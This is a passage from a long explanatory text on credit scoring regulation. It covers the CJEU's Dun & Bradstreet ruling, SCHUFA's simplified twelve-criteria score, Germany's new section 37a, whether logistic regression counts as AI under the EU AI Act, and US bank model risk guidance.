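OQ's case settled when people can ask for the logic behind a score, but not how much explanation they should get. The CJEU addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

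A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose, and the expert recommended disclosures that would have come close to publishing a scorecard. CK would receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

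The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse because the calculation is too complex to explain.

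The judges suggested, as one example, that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this for any model by changing an input and running the model again. The two-tree model in the section on American lending refused an applicant with a recent missed payment and 60% card utilisation because the total exceeded 0.5. The total would have been 0.4 with utilisation of 50% or less, or 0.3 without the missed payment. The lender can therefore tell the applicant, without using Shapley values or a comparison group, that either change alone would have led to approval.

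When a model has hundreds of inputs, the company has to choose which of many possible changes to mention, and it may choose badly. With a points table, the applicant can try out every change. But the ruling limits regression's advantage, because a bureau cannot comply simply by sending people its formula, even a readable one. A short table of whole-number points might count as a concise explanation, but a page of coefficients and weights of evidence probably would not.

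A European bureau has to explain how it used the information, whereas a US lender's notice only has to name the main factors.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers some of the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, so parts of a formula can still stay confidential.

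### A simpler regression

SCHUFA was already redesigning its score when the first ruling came. Its managers presented the plans in 2024, as heise online reported. At the time, SCHUFA had more than 50 scores. Six were for whole industries, such as banking and telecommunications, and others were for particular transactions or individual clients. Consumers who asked for their own score saw a weighted average that, as Birkholz admitted, did not really play a role in decisions. SCHUFA also had an online score simulator, but users often learned only that the effect of a new contract depended on the individual case.

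Andre Muhle, who headed SCHUFA's department for decision strategies, explained that taking out a credit card with a new bank involved six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest card and the number of bank contracts. Each was statistically highly significant, but they interacted, so the same new card could affect two people's scores differently. SCHUFA decided to remove these interactions as far as possible, so that a card application would involve at most two or three factors.

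The managers also preferred monotonic patterns. Almost 90% of consumers had not taken out a loan in the previous year, and their risk was below average. Risk rose among those who had taken out one or more. Muhle considered a steady rise like this easier to understand.

SCHUFA kept logistic regression. Birkholz ruled out complex AI models because they would bring a further "loss of explainability". However, consumers could not follow the old scores either, and at least some of those were apparently already regressions, since the managers spoke of keeping a familiar method. The difficulty came from the number of inputs and the interactions between them.

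Simplifying the score reduced its accuracy. SCHUFA had developed its industry scores in 2016 on data from 2014, and Muhle said that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly. SCHUFA then dropped inputs that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, which offset the gain, so it expected the new score to be about as accurate as the old one. heise online gives no figures for either effect. A client who compares only the old and new scores could miss the loss, which would show in a comparison with a less restricted model built on the same recent data.

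### Twelve criteria and one person's score

Consumers have been able to see the new score since 17 March 2026. SCHUFA adds up the points for twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. The old method used about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas's PwC Legal briefing, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

Huertas lists the consumer's age among the criteria, but Biallo (2026), a consumer finance publication, reports SCHUFA's statement that age, origin, gender and name do not enter the score. The points in the table below come from SCHUFA's descriptions of six criteria. For the other six, the money transfer company Profee gives maximum values: 66 points for new instalment loans, 61 for the remaining term of instalment loans, 55 for a mortgage, 38 for an identity check, 36 for the age of the latest credit line and 19 for completed loans. Profee's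 figures match SCHUFA's wherever both are available, and all twelve maximums add up to 999.

Suppose a woman moved house three months ago, after more than 20 years in the same flat. She has never defaulted. In the past year she opened one current account, and two online shops checked her credit several months apart. Her credit card is six years old, and her oldest bank contract is ten years old. The 200 points for the remaining criteria are an assumption.

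| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Six years | 59 |
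| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Six other criteria | Up to 275 | Assumed | 200 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 725 |

The top class starts at 776 points, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad. If the woman had stayed in her old flat, she would have had the full 94 points for her address and a total of 819, enough for the top class. Even after the move, she would have reached it with 788 points if she had not opened the account and the shops had not checked her credit. She can work out both results without asking SCHUFA, and they are the kind of information the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case.

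The table also lets outsiders question the weights. SCHUFA gives 264 points to people without a payment default and 100 to people who have just settled one, a difference of 164. It calculates no score for people with an unpaid default and reports the default to its clients instead. Someone with three enquiries for accounts or cards and four from shops loses 216 points, more than the 164 for a default that has just been settled. Enquiries account for 22% of the 999 possible points, which fits SCHUFA's statement that it cut their weight from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. SCHUFA also counts several enquiries within 28 days as one, so that comparing offers lowers the score less.

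Not all the criteria are monotonic. People without a credit card get 24 points, those whose first card is less than six months old get none, and those whose first card is in its first full year get only 23. A first card therefore lowers the score for more than a year before it starts to help. The scorecard puts people who have no card in a separate bin, as described earlier for missing values.

SCHUFA names both logistic regression and gradient tree boosting as methods that it currently uses, but it does not say which scores use which. The managers' statements in 2024 point to regression for the new score. The points table by itself would not prove it, because a boosted model whose trees each ask about only one input also reduces to a sum of points per criterion. SCHUFA may use boosting for some of the older industry scores or for individual clients. In any case, SCHUFA uses boosting while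 subject to the GDPR and has disclosed its methods to the data protection authority, so it evidently does not think that the GDPR requires regression. (Whether either method counts as AI under the EU's AI Act is a separate question.)

### How far the law caused the redesign

SCHUFA began the project in 2022, more than a year before the first ruling and about three years before the second, so the rulings cannot have prompted it. The lawsuit itself might have prompted it, since the Wiesbaden court had referred OQ's case to Luxembourg in October 2021. SCHUFA took part in the proceedings and could have foreseen that it might soon have to explain its scores.

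SCHUFA itself gives other reasons, including changes in consumer behaviour since 2016, such as the growth of very small loans and comparison websites, and people's wish for control over their data. Birkholz also mentioned criticism from politicians and the unsatisfactory simulator. Companies have an interest in presenting such changes as voluntary, so these statements do not rule out legal pressure. Huertas argues that the rulings made SCHUFA's earlier approach untenable and greater transparency practically unavoidable.

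That argument is convincing for secrecy. In 2018 SCHUFA refused to tell OQ which inputs it used or how it weighted them, and after the Austrian ruling it could no longer refuse such a request just by citing trade secrets. The argument is weaker for the form of the model. Neither ruling requires a bureau to use twelve criteria, remove interactions or publish its points. SCHUFA could have kept its old scores and told each person who asked how different data would have changed the result. Its managers had also chosen regression without interactions by 2024, before the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain.

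The law therefore probably helped to end the secrecy and may have encouraged the simplification. It does not explain why SCHUFA chose regression, which the company was already using.

### Why most clients had not switched

SCHUFA's clients could use the new score from April 2025. By March 2026, about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, including eight of the 100 largest clients. SCHUFA expected about 50% of all clients and 25 of the 100 largest to be using it by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

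Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain its approval before they switch to the new score, probably because the score feeds into risk models that supervisors have already examined. Birkholz expected banks to need two to three years to understand the changes and complete this process. The new score is simpler than the one it replaces, so complexity does not explain the delay. The approval requirement makes it harder to replace whatever model a bank already uses, which at most banks is a regression.

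The slow change also weakens SCHUFA's claim that consumers and companies now see the same score, which is true only for companies that have switched. A person can look up a score of 800, add up the twelve numbers, and still be refused by a bank that relies on an older industry score with different inputs.

### Complaints about a score that anyone can add up

SCHUFA expected 83% of consumers to stay in the same score class, 9% to move up and 8% to move down, according to Huertas. If these shares hold for all 68 million people in its files, more than five million moved down.

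The consumer federation vzbv reviewed complaints that local advice centres received between March and May 2026. The complaints show what some people still could not understand after SCHUFA had published the points. The centres had picked out particularly striking cases, so vzbv warns that the complaints do not show how common such problems are.

Some complaints were about service. One man received no reply to a written request for information and a correction. SCHUFA would correct the age of another man's address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Others asked about their own score and received a general description of the method. The right to an explanation already covers requests like these, and a simpler model does not help if they go unanswered.

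Other people understood how they had lost points but not why the criterion should count. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another wondered why an old credit card was a good sign, since that seemed to reward living on credit. A third had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. SCHUFA justifies its criteria statistically. For example, people who moved recently have payment difficulties more often. That correlation is a reason to include the criterion, but it does not show that a particular person is a risk, and the CJEU's rulings do not require a bureau to show that.

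Some of this frustration may come from the simplicity of the score. Because it is a plain sum of points, a recent move lowers it by the same amount whatever else is in the person's file. SCHUFA removed interactions because people found them hard to follow, and some people now object that the score ignores their circumstances. The review does not show whether an interaction would have helped these complainants.

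A 22-year-old complained of losing points for being young. SCHUFA does not score age itself, but it gives up to 244 points for how long someone has had their address, oldest credit card and oldest bank contract. Someone of that age who opened a first account with an overdraft at 18 and has no credit card gets 47 of the 150 points available for the card and the bank contract.

### Section 37a and the Consumer Credit Directive

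Germany replaced the doubtful section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act with a new section 37a, which has been in force since 20 November 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and the reasons for the change, which include recent CJEU rulings. The new section covers both producing and using scores, which closes the gap that the Wiesbaden court had noticed.

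Section 37a forbids a bureau to use age, gender, name, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and sensitive data such as health or religion. It also forbids address data, which the old law allowed as long as a score did not rest on them alone. SCHUFA's 94 points for the age of an address may therefore be in doubt. The committee was concerned that address data could lead to discrimination, and the age of an address does not reveal where somebody lives. But SCHUFA has to process a person's address records to calculate it, and the committee declared the use of address data in scores inadmissible without exception. The committee's report does not discuss this criterion.

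The act's only requirement for the model itself is that the data be demonstrably relevant under a "scientifically recognised" mathematical and statistical method, a condition the old law also had. Logistic regression meets it, and gradient boosting almost certainly does too.

Regression has a clearer advantage when a consumer asks for information. The bureau must disclose the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. It must keep this information for a year. SCHUFA can read the weights off its points table. A bureau with a boosted model would need a post-hoc explanation and again have to choose what to compare the person with. The act does not define "weight", so a Shapley value might qualify, but a cautious lawyer would prefer the points table.

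The committee suggests that a bureau could express how meaningful a score is with the Gini coefficient, which equals twice the AUC minus one. The coefficient is the same for every consumer, so people learn little from it about their own score. The committee also suggests comparing the score with those of other parts of the population, which seems more useful.

People can also contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide. The committee estimates that companies will face about 20,000 challenges a year and spend 15 minutes on each, which leaves little time to reconsider a case. The far-right AfD party, which voted against the bill, objected that applicants would consent to wider use of their data in return for better terms, since section 37a leaves the GDPR's exception for consent in place.

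The same legislation, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), brings the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive into German law. Under Article 18 of the directive, a lender that used automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness must, if the consumer asks, clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. Consumers can also state their view and ask for a review. This right is broader than the GDPR's because it also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision. German lenders must also tell borrowers if they used automated processing to personalise an offer.

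The directive does not prescribe a type of model either, but it makes the SCHUFA score a smaller part of what a lender has to explain. Lenders may now grant a consumer loan only if the borrower's income, expenses and other financial circumstances show that he or she is likely to be able to repay it. None of SCHUFA's twelve criteria measures income or savings. SCHUFA will not count the €300,000 held by the man with a score of 695, but he can point to it when he asks a bank to review a refusal.

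## The EU AI Act and whether plain regression counts as AI

SCHUFA uses both logistic regression and boosted trees, and the GDPR applies equally to both. The EU's AI Act may treat them differently. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties will apply to a boosted model that scores loan applicants, but to an ordinary scorecard only if logistic regression counts as AI. Banks, a civil liberties group and departments of the European Commission have disagreed about whether it does.

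### Two routes to high risk

Annex III of the Act classifies evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a credit bureau's scoring system as high-risk even if other companies make the decisions. The guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies, only set prices, or only support lending that the Commission considers inessential, such as premium credit cards and holiday loans. They also exclude a model that a bank uses only to calculate its capital, but not one that it also uses to score applicants.

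The AI Act's high-risk classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the score's influence on the decision matters.

Medical software usually becomes high-risk through device law. Under the same European Commission draft, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A surgical risk calculator could therefore be high-risk if it counts as AI.

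Annex III also covers some healthcare uses directly, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. In one of the draft's examples, a system that evaluates who is eligible for a mammogram is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

### What the duties require of a model

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. Four of the duties bear most directly on the choice of model:

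| Duty | Who must be able to understand | What they must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Authorities and outside assessors | The system's general logic, main design choices and assumptions |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The deployer | The output, well enough to interpret it and use it appropriately |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The staff who supervise the system | Its capacities and limits, and its output, so that they can override it |
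| Explanation (Article 86) | The affected person | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Article 14 calls for supervising staff to interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". That phrase would make little sense if every high-risk model had to be readable without tools. A bank could therefore document a boosted model, test its Shapley values, and train loan officers to use them.

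Article 13 is the most open to a stricter reading, because it requires the system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent". But the system only has to be transparent enough for the deployer to use its output, which does not require following every step of the calculation. Post-hoc explanations that change erratically between similar applicants might fail this standard, as might a logistic regression if its vendor shows a hospital only a number.

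The right to an explanation in Article 86 has two gaps. It covers only the systems in Annex III, so patients do not have this right when software is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. It also covers only decisions taken by the deployer. In one of the Commission's draft examples, a credit agency deploys the scoring system and passes the scores to other companies, which decide about loans or phone contracts. Read literally, Article 86 might then give refused applicants no claim against the agency or the company that refused them. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, and a court could close this one by similar reasoning. Applicants may also have rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

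Companies still lack detailed technical standards for meeting these duties. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A bank choosing a model now therefore has to guess what an authority will accept as "sufficiently transparent", and regression is the safer choice.

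### The definition and the sentence about regression

These duties apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's introductory text, distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and from systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons".

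The EU AI Act does not mention regression. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "statistical approaches" among the techniques that counted as AI, but the final Act has no such list. During the negotiations, banks, credit bureaus and finance companies asked for an explicit exemption for plain regression. They proposed in the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024) that the recitals describe linear and logistic regression as a concern only when combined with machine learning. The legislators did not adopt that wording.

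The dispute then moved to the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI. In December 2024 the Commission told member states that it considered logistic regression to be AI, according to *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Two months later, a disagreement between its departments over the same question delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission published them on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July.

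Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or imitate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Optimisation here means searching for the numbers that make some quantity as large or small as possible. Logistic regression is, strictly speaking, a model whose coefficients a computer finds by optimisation, rather than an optimisation method itself. The Commission's loose wording is one source of the disagreement.

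### The case that a scorecard falls outside the Act

Banks and insurers read paragraph 42 as excluding regression itself. The next sentence supports this reading. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and "those models" can only sensibly mean the regressions. The Commission adds that many years of established use may indicate basic data processing, and lenders have used regression for decades.

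The history also suggests that the Commission meant to exclude scorecards. Its officials knew that banks were asking about credit scoring, and the finance industry saw the result as a success. Leaseurope's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement from the European leasing industry, credits the industry's lobbying with moving the Commission towards a narrower definition. The EU's insurance supervisor has since quoted the sentence in a formal opinion, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing.

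In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), banks and insurers write that people specify the structure of a regression, anyone can trace the effect of each input, and the model does not change by itself. On this view, a regression used on its own is closer to conventional software than to a neural network.

Some of these points are not enough to support the industry's position. The Act's definition does not mention traceability. Under the definition, a system may adapt after deployment but does not have to, as the Commission's guidelines confirm. A bank can also train a boosted model once and leave it unchanged for years, so the lack of later learning does not distinguish regression from boosting.

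### The case that a scorecard learned from data falls inside

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, reads the same paragraph the opposite way. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that paragraph 42 is about systems for improving optimisation. Regression appears there as an example of the methods such systems speed up. The Commission's other examples are weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, neither of which involves decisions about people. Paragraph 45 then contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". On this reading, the exclusion covers software that fits a regression faster but not a regression that scores loan applicants.

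The Act's wording strengthens this argument. Under Recital 12, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and the ICCL notes that any one of the three is enough. Fitting a regression to data on past borrowers is modelling in the ordinary sense. The Commission's own guidelines describe basic data processing as involving none of the three at any stage of a system's life.

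The guidelines' account of supervised learning, a standard form of machine learning, also fits a scorecard. The developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and the system learns how inputs relate to outcomes, then applies this to new cases. In the scorecard by Poretschkin and Naeven described earlier, a borrower loses 28 points for two or more late payments. A person chose that grouping, but the 28 came from the records of past borrowers. The scorecard is therefore hard to describe as a set of rules defined solely by people.

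The age of a method is also a poor test of whether it counts as AI. The ICCL calls this part of the Commission's reasoning bizarre, and the Commission applies it inconsistently. Its guidelines class early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although these are also decades old.

A separate exclusion for "simple prediction systems" does not settle the matter either. It covers systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, and most of the examples predict an average. A model that gave every loan applicant the average default rate would have an AUC of 0.5, and a useful scorecard does better. If regression counted as the basic rule, the exclusion would also cover any boosted model that predicted no better than a regression. A model's legal status would then depend on an accuracy test, which seems unlikely to have been the intention.

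The second reading fits the Act better, though the first is probably what the Commission meant in 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also rule out automatic exclusions, because each system must be judged by its own structure and function.

### Regression as one part of a larger system

Even the German industry's position paper accepts that some regressions may be part of an AI system. For example, a bank might use one program to create and select inputs, retrain the model regularly, and use logistic regression only for the last step. Under the paper's approach, the classification would depend on whether the other components materially shape the decision and whether fixed rules fully determine what those components do.

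Many modern scorecards could be hard to classify on this test. VantageScore's developers used machine learning to find patterns for a points table, as the section on American lending described. A European lender that did the same could not easily claim that people had specified the whole model. The same doubt might arise if software chose the bins for each input, even though the finished table would be as easy to read as one made by hand.

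### What later guidance has settled

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, do not resolve the question. Their long discussion of credit scoring does not mention regression. It says only that a system must first meet the definition of AI, and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

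Industry bodies do not treat the 2025 exclusion as secure. The German banks and insurers wrote in April 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act, might be reconsidering the exclusion. In June the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still saw considerable room for interpretation in how the Act treats linear and logistic regression. Finance Finland, which represents Finnish financial companies, wants both methods excluded unequivocally.

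Bank supervisors have said more about the risk of these models than about whether they count as AI. According to the European Banking Federation, the European Central Bank does not consider credit models risky if they use only regression or decision trees and are under human supervision. The Federation says the European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for EU banks, takes a similar view. But a low-risk model can still be AI, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk without distinguishing between methods.

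In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the Act with EU banking law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks may have to do some work to combine the two sets of rules, but much of what the Act requires will be familiar to them.

### A reason to keep regression

If the first reading holds, a lender that keeps a plain regression avoids all the high-risk duties. It need not prepare the Act's technical documentation, register the system in an EU database, keep the required logs, or assess the effects on fundamental rights. It also does not risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, said soon after the guidelines appeared that the exclusion could take many credit and insurance models out of the high-risk regime, but that authorities or courts might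 not follow it.

This incentive would favour regression over models that applicants and loan officers can understand just as easily. Suppose two lenders use identical points tables with twelve criteria, but one derived its table from a logistic regression and the other from boosted trees that each split on a single input. The second lender would probably have to meet the high-risk duties, while the exclusion would spare the first.

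How much a lender would save depends on what other rules already require of it. The German banks point out that they already document, validate and monitor their regressions, and the Act lets banks meet some of its duties through their existing governance rules. A credit bureau or an online lender without a banking licence would save more, because neither faces the same supervision.

### The new dates

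The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. As the law firm Cooley reports, the duties for systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms this date for assessing creditworthiness. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

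The requirements for medical software may also ease. The amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's duties where product law already has equivalent requirements for AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in state-run hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. SCHUFA's new score has been available to clients since April 2025, so it would be exempt for now even if a court decided that regression is AI. If SCHUFA drops the age of a person's address from the score before December 2027 to comply with Germany's new section 37a, the revised score should be exempt too.

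The exemption gives lenders a reason to keep an existing model unchanged, whatever its type. A bank that introduces a boosted model in November 2027 could run it without the high-risk duties, while a bank that replaces its scorecard with the same model a month later would have to meet them all. If a bank also uses its lending model to calculate its capital, the European Commission suggests using the existing rules on material changes to capital models to help decide when the exemption ends.

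These dates also limit how much of regression's continued use the Act can explain. Lenders and hospitals chose regression long before the Act existed, and no high-risk duty has yet made another method more expensive. The Act can affect only their later choices. Until the Commission or the CJEU settles the definition of AI, a cautious lender has a reason to keep its regression model but no guarantee that the model will be exempt.

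## Bank supervisors and the approval of credit risk models

The AI Act's duties for credit scoring are still a year away, but supervisors have examined banks' lending models for decades. They want to know whether a bank will misjudge its losses, and they can ask for the data and code as well as the formula.

For fifteen years, the main text in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies wanted people with no stake in a model to examine it before the bank used it, and to have enough authority to get it changed or rejected.

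### What validators check

Model validation under SR 11-7 starts with the design. Developers have to explain the mathematics in detail, justify the inputs and compare their approach with alternatives. Under the guidance, the design should also be "generally supported by published research and sound industry practice". In 2011 a bank could meet that standard for logistic regression by citing textbooks. Gradient boosting was only about ten years old and had little history in bank lending, so developers who used it needed more evidence to justify it.

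Modelers who used boosted trees also had more settings to justify. They had to choose how many trees to grow, how deep to make them, how much weight to give each one, and the smallest group of borrowers a tree may separate out. Five candidate values for each setting give 625 versions of the model, and a validator may ask why the bank chose the one it did. Analysts who use regression also make choices, mainly about inputs and bins, but they can usually justify each choice separately.

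Validators also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. In the three-input regression described earlier, they know the answer in advance, because ten more percentage points of card utilisation multiply the odds of default by 1.22 for everyone. In the two-tree model from the section on American lending, going from 50% to 51% utilisation multiplies the odds by 1.35 for someone without a recent missed payment and by 3.67 for someone with one. Anyone can see these jumps by reading the two trees. With 500 trees, the validator has to search for them, and testing every combination of five values for each of ten inputs takes nearly 9.8 million calculations. A computer can do these quickly, but a person still has to decide which jumps make sense. A scorecard's output also jumps at the edge of every bin, but its points table shows each jump.

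Once a model is in use, the bank has to check its data and code, look for changes among its applicants, and track how often staff override the result. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, point out that analysts can easily interpret this monitoring for each input of a regression. If average utilisation among applicants rises from 40% to 50% and nothing else changes, the average score in the three-input model falls by 5.8 points regardless of which applicants' utilisation rose, whereas in a boosted model the fall depends on which applicants changed.

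Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. On the scale used earlier, a score of 600 means that about one borrower in 31 will default, so the bank expects about 161 defaults among 5,000 such borrowers. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between 137 and 186 about 95% of the time. If 200 borrowers default, the validator has to find out why. A recession can push many borrowers into default at once, so a bad year does not prove that the model ranks people wrongly. The agencies' list of possible causes includes errors in interaction terms and in assumptions of linearity, which are typical weaknesses of regression. SR 11-7 therefore gave validators grounds to criticise a scorecard as well as a boosted model.

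Back-testing and benchmarking cost about the same for any model, because a back-test needs only predictions and outcomes, and benchmarking only compares one model's output with another's. A bank can keep its scorecard and use a boosted model as the benchmark. Complexity adds cost mainly in the design review, the sensitivity tests and the documentation, because someone has to work out why the model behaves as it does and write it down.

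### The American guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the new guidance, is much shorter than SR 11-7 and leaves more to each bank.

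| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Complexity | Increases model risk | Increases inherent risk, which the bank weighs together with how it uses the model |
| Review of the design | Consistent with published research and industry practice | Critical analysis, which may rely on interpretability measures or benchmarking |
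| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

The warning about complexity is therefore old, and the more important change for flexible models is in the design review. The agencies now accept that studying the underlying theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or a comparison with other models "may be more practical" for others. No economic theory predicts what the 500 trees in a boosted model should look like, but a validator can calculate Shapley values for a sample of applicants, check that missed payments count against them, and investigate the cases in which the boosted model and the old scorecard disagree most. The agencies also dropped the line about published research and industry practice, which had favoured the methods banks already used.

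Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank should examine a model depends heavily on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with the amount of business that relies on it. Complexity also adds to the work, but a plain scorecard would still need a thorough review if the bank used it to decide most of its credit card applications. A boosted model that the bank was trying out on a small group of customers might need little more than monitoring.

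Banks that buy a model have a harder task, because sound practice includes understanding its design, development data and performance even if the vendor keeps the code secret. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), this is a high bar for small banks with little influence over a large vendor. CRA is a consultancy that sells help with such reviews, but the difficulty is real. A vendor can explain a points table in a short document, whereas explaining a boosted model requires test results that the bank may be unable to reproduce.

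The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it were law. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. This could include action against a bank that cannot explain why its boosted model approved thousands of bad loans, or against one with a badly built scorecard.

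### Whether a scorecard is still a model

The definition now includes the word "complex" and excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". A loan officer applies a scorecard by adding up perhaps a dozen numbers, which a spreadsheet can do. A bank that wanted to avoid validating its scorecard could argue that adding up these numbers is simple arithmetic.

The argument is weak. The points come from a logistic regression, so they rest on statistical theory, and the bank treats the total as an estimate of default risk. In a footnote, the agencies write that their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models", which can hardly exclude logistic regression, the most traditional statistical model in lending. There is a stronger case for excluding a points table that loan officers drew up from experience, without statistics. SR 11-7 covered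 methods with wholly judgmental inputs, as long as the output was a number.

The narrower definition does not separate regression from machine learning either. CRA thinks it may exclude some common machine-learning techniques, such as k-means clustering, which banks use to sort customers into groups.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance. SR 26-2 does not mention credit scoring. The definition matters less than it does under the AI Act, however, because a bank whose scorecard fell outside SR 26-2 would escape only principles that supervisors cannot enforce directly. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

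### Examiners' questions about AI

In the same bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. CRA still described the request as planned in July, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Such requests can worry banks even when they contain no rules. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier one, which five agencies issued in March 2021. The Risk.net article *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, apparently about that request, reports that some people in the industry thought it could hold back promising models, including some for credit decisions. A bank deciding in 2026 whether to spend two years on a boosted model has a similar reason to wait for the new request and whatever guidance follows.

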